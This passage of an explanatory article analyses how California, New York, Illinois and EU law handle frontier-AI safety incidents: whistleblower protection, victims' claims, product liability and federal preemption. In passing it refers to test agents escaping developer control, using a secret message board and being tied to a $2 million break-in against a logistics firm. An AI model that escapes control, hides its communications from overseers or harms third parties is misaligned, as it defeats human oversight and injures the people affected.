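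An investigation could make the companies hand over records that they have so far described only in their own words, but it might not do much to prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company threatened with losing market access can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as restricting internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. None of the three American laws sets an outside standard of this kind for how companies run their tests.

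### Employees who report a danger

Because the company holds the evidence, the state's best source may be an employee. California forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and share reports with directors at least every quarter.

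This protection could have helped before the Hugging Face breach, when staff saw warning signs that never reached the people leading the response. A report through the anonymous channel would have gone to senior managers, but possibly not until the end of the quarter, too late to prevent the attack.

The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the security team would probably qualify. A researcher who happened to see agents using a secret message board might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations. Outside evaluators such as METR's staff are not covered, because they are not employees of the developer. The act protects reports to officials and managers, but not to journalists.

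The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, unless the employee is reporting a violation. Someone who knew only about the $2 million break-in might not meet either condition.

Illinois's engrossed bill contains similar protections, and the enacted law still defines covered employees and keeps their reports confidential. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on other laws. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act.

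### Claims by the victim

The logistics firm cannot sue under the RAISE Act, which expressly creates no private right to do so. The engrossed Illinois bill has the same rule, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under that state's act. But the state laws leave other legal duties in place, so the firm could still sue for negligence or under laws against computer intrusion.

A developer's published framework might help the firm in court. If the developer had promised to monitor its test agents around the clock and failed to, the firm could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. This gives developers another reason to promise little. SB 1047 would have gone further. Fisher Phillips lists strict liability among the bill's provisions, and under strict liability a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

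Europe's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It compensates people, not companies, so the logistics firm could not use it, though customers harmed by the theft might try. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want the agent to escape, or whether to examine what the developer did to prevent it.

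### Should federal law override the states?

Congress could preempt the state acts by passing a law that overrides them, but as of early December 2026 it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. California's act remains in force, and the New York and Illinois acts are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

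Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not face different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Federal officials also have access to intelligence about foreign hackers that a state emergency office lacks, and are better placed to judge whether an incident threatens national security.

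The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is so far quite small. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, although the reporting deadlines still differ. A company that reports every critical safety incident to California, New York and Illinois within 72 hours will meet all three ordinary deadlines. The Illinois audit is a larger burden, but a developer with revenue above $500 million can afford it. The patchwork argument will become stronger if more states pass laws with different definitions.

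Opponents of preemption say states are acting because Congress has not. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said when signing SB 315 that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois. He blamed the delay on special interests that profit from having no regulation. Repealing the state laws now would leave the September accord, which nobody can enforce, as the main American commitment on companies' own tests.

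The state laws already offer a way to avoid duplicate reporting. California and New York may let a company meet their incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Illinois requires its emergency agency to designate suitable federal rules for its whole act, not just incident reporting, but only if those rules also include independent audits. California's act also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

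Congress could give companies a single set of rules without lowering the standard by passing a federal law at least as demanding as the state ones. It could also give a federal body the power, which states lack, to test a model and delay its release. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is a good argument for such a federal law, but it does not justify cancelling the state duties before a federal replacement exists.
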